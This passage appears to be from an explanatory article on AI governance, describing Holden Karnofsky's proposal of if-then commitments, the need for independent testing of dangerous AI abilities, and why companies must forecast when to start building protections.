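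One reader replied that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. A group could therefore choose a somewhat arbitrary milestone and train itself to respond. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a similar idea in 2024, called if-then commitments. A company or government commits now to having certain protections in place if an AI system gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying development or release if they aren't ready. In his main example, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protections have to stop users from easily getting that help. People who disagree about whether or when an AI system will gain such an ability can still agree on what to do if one does.

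If-then commitments need a reliable test for the ability, and someone outside the company should judge the result, because the company will be under pressure to find that its system falls just short. Companies that make these commitments also still need to forecast. If the protections take a year to build, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the ability will appear within that year, a company that starts building only when its tests detect the ability has the same chance of having to halt a project or break its promise before the year is over. To avoid that risk, it has to start building before the ability appears, based on a forecast.
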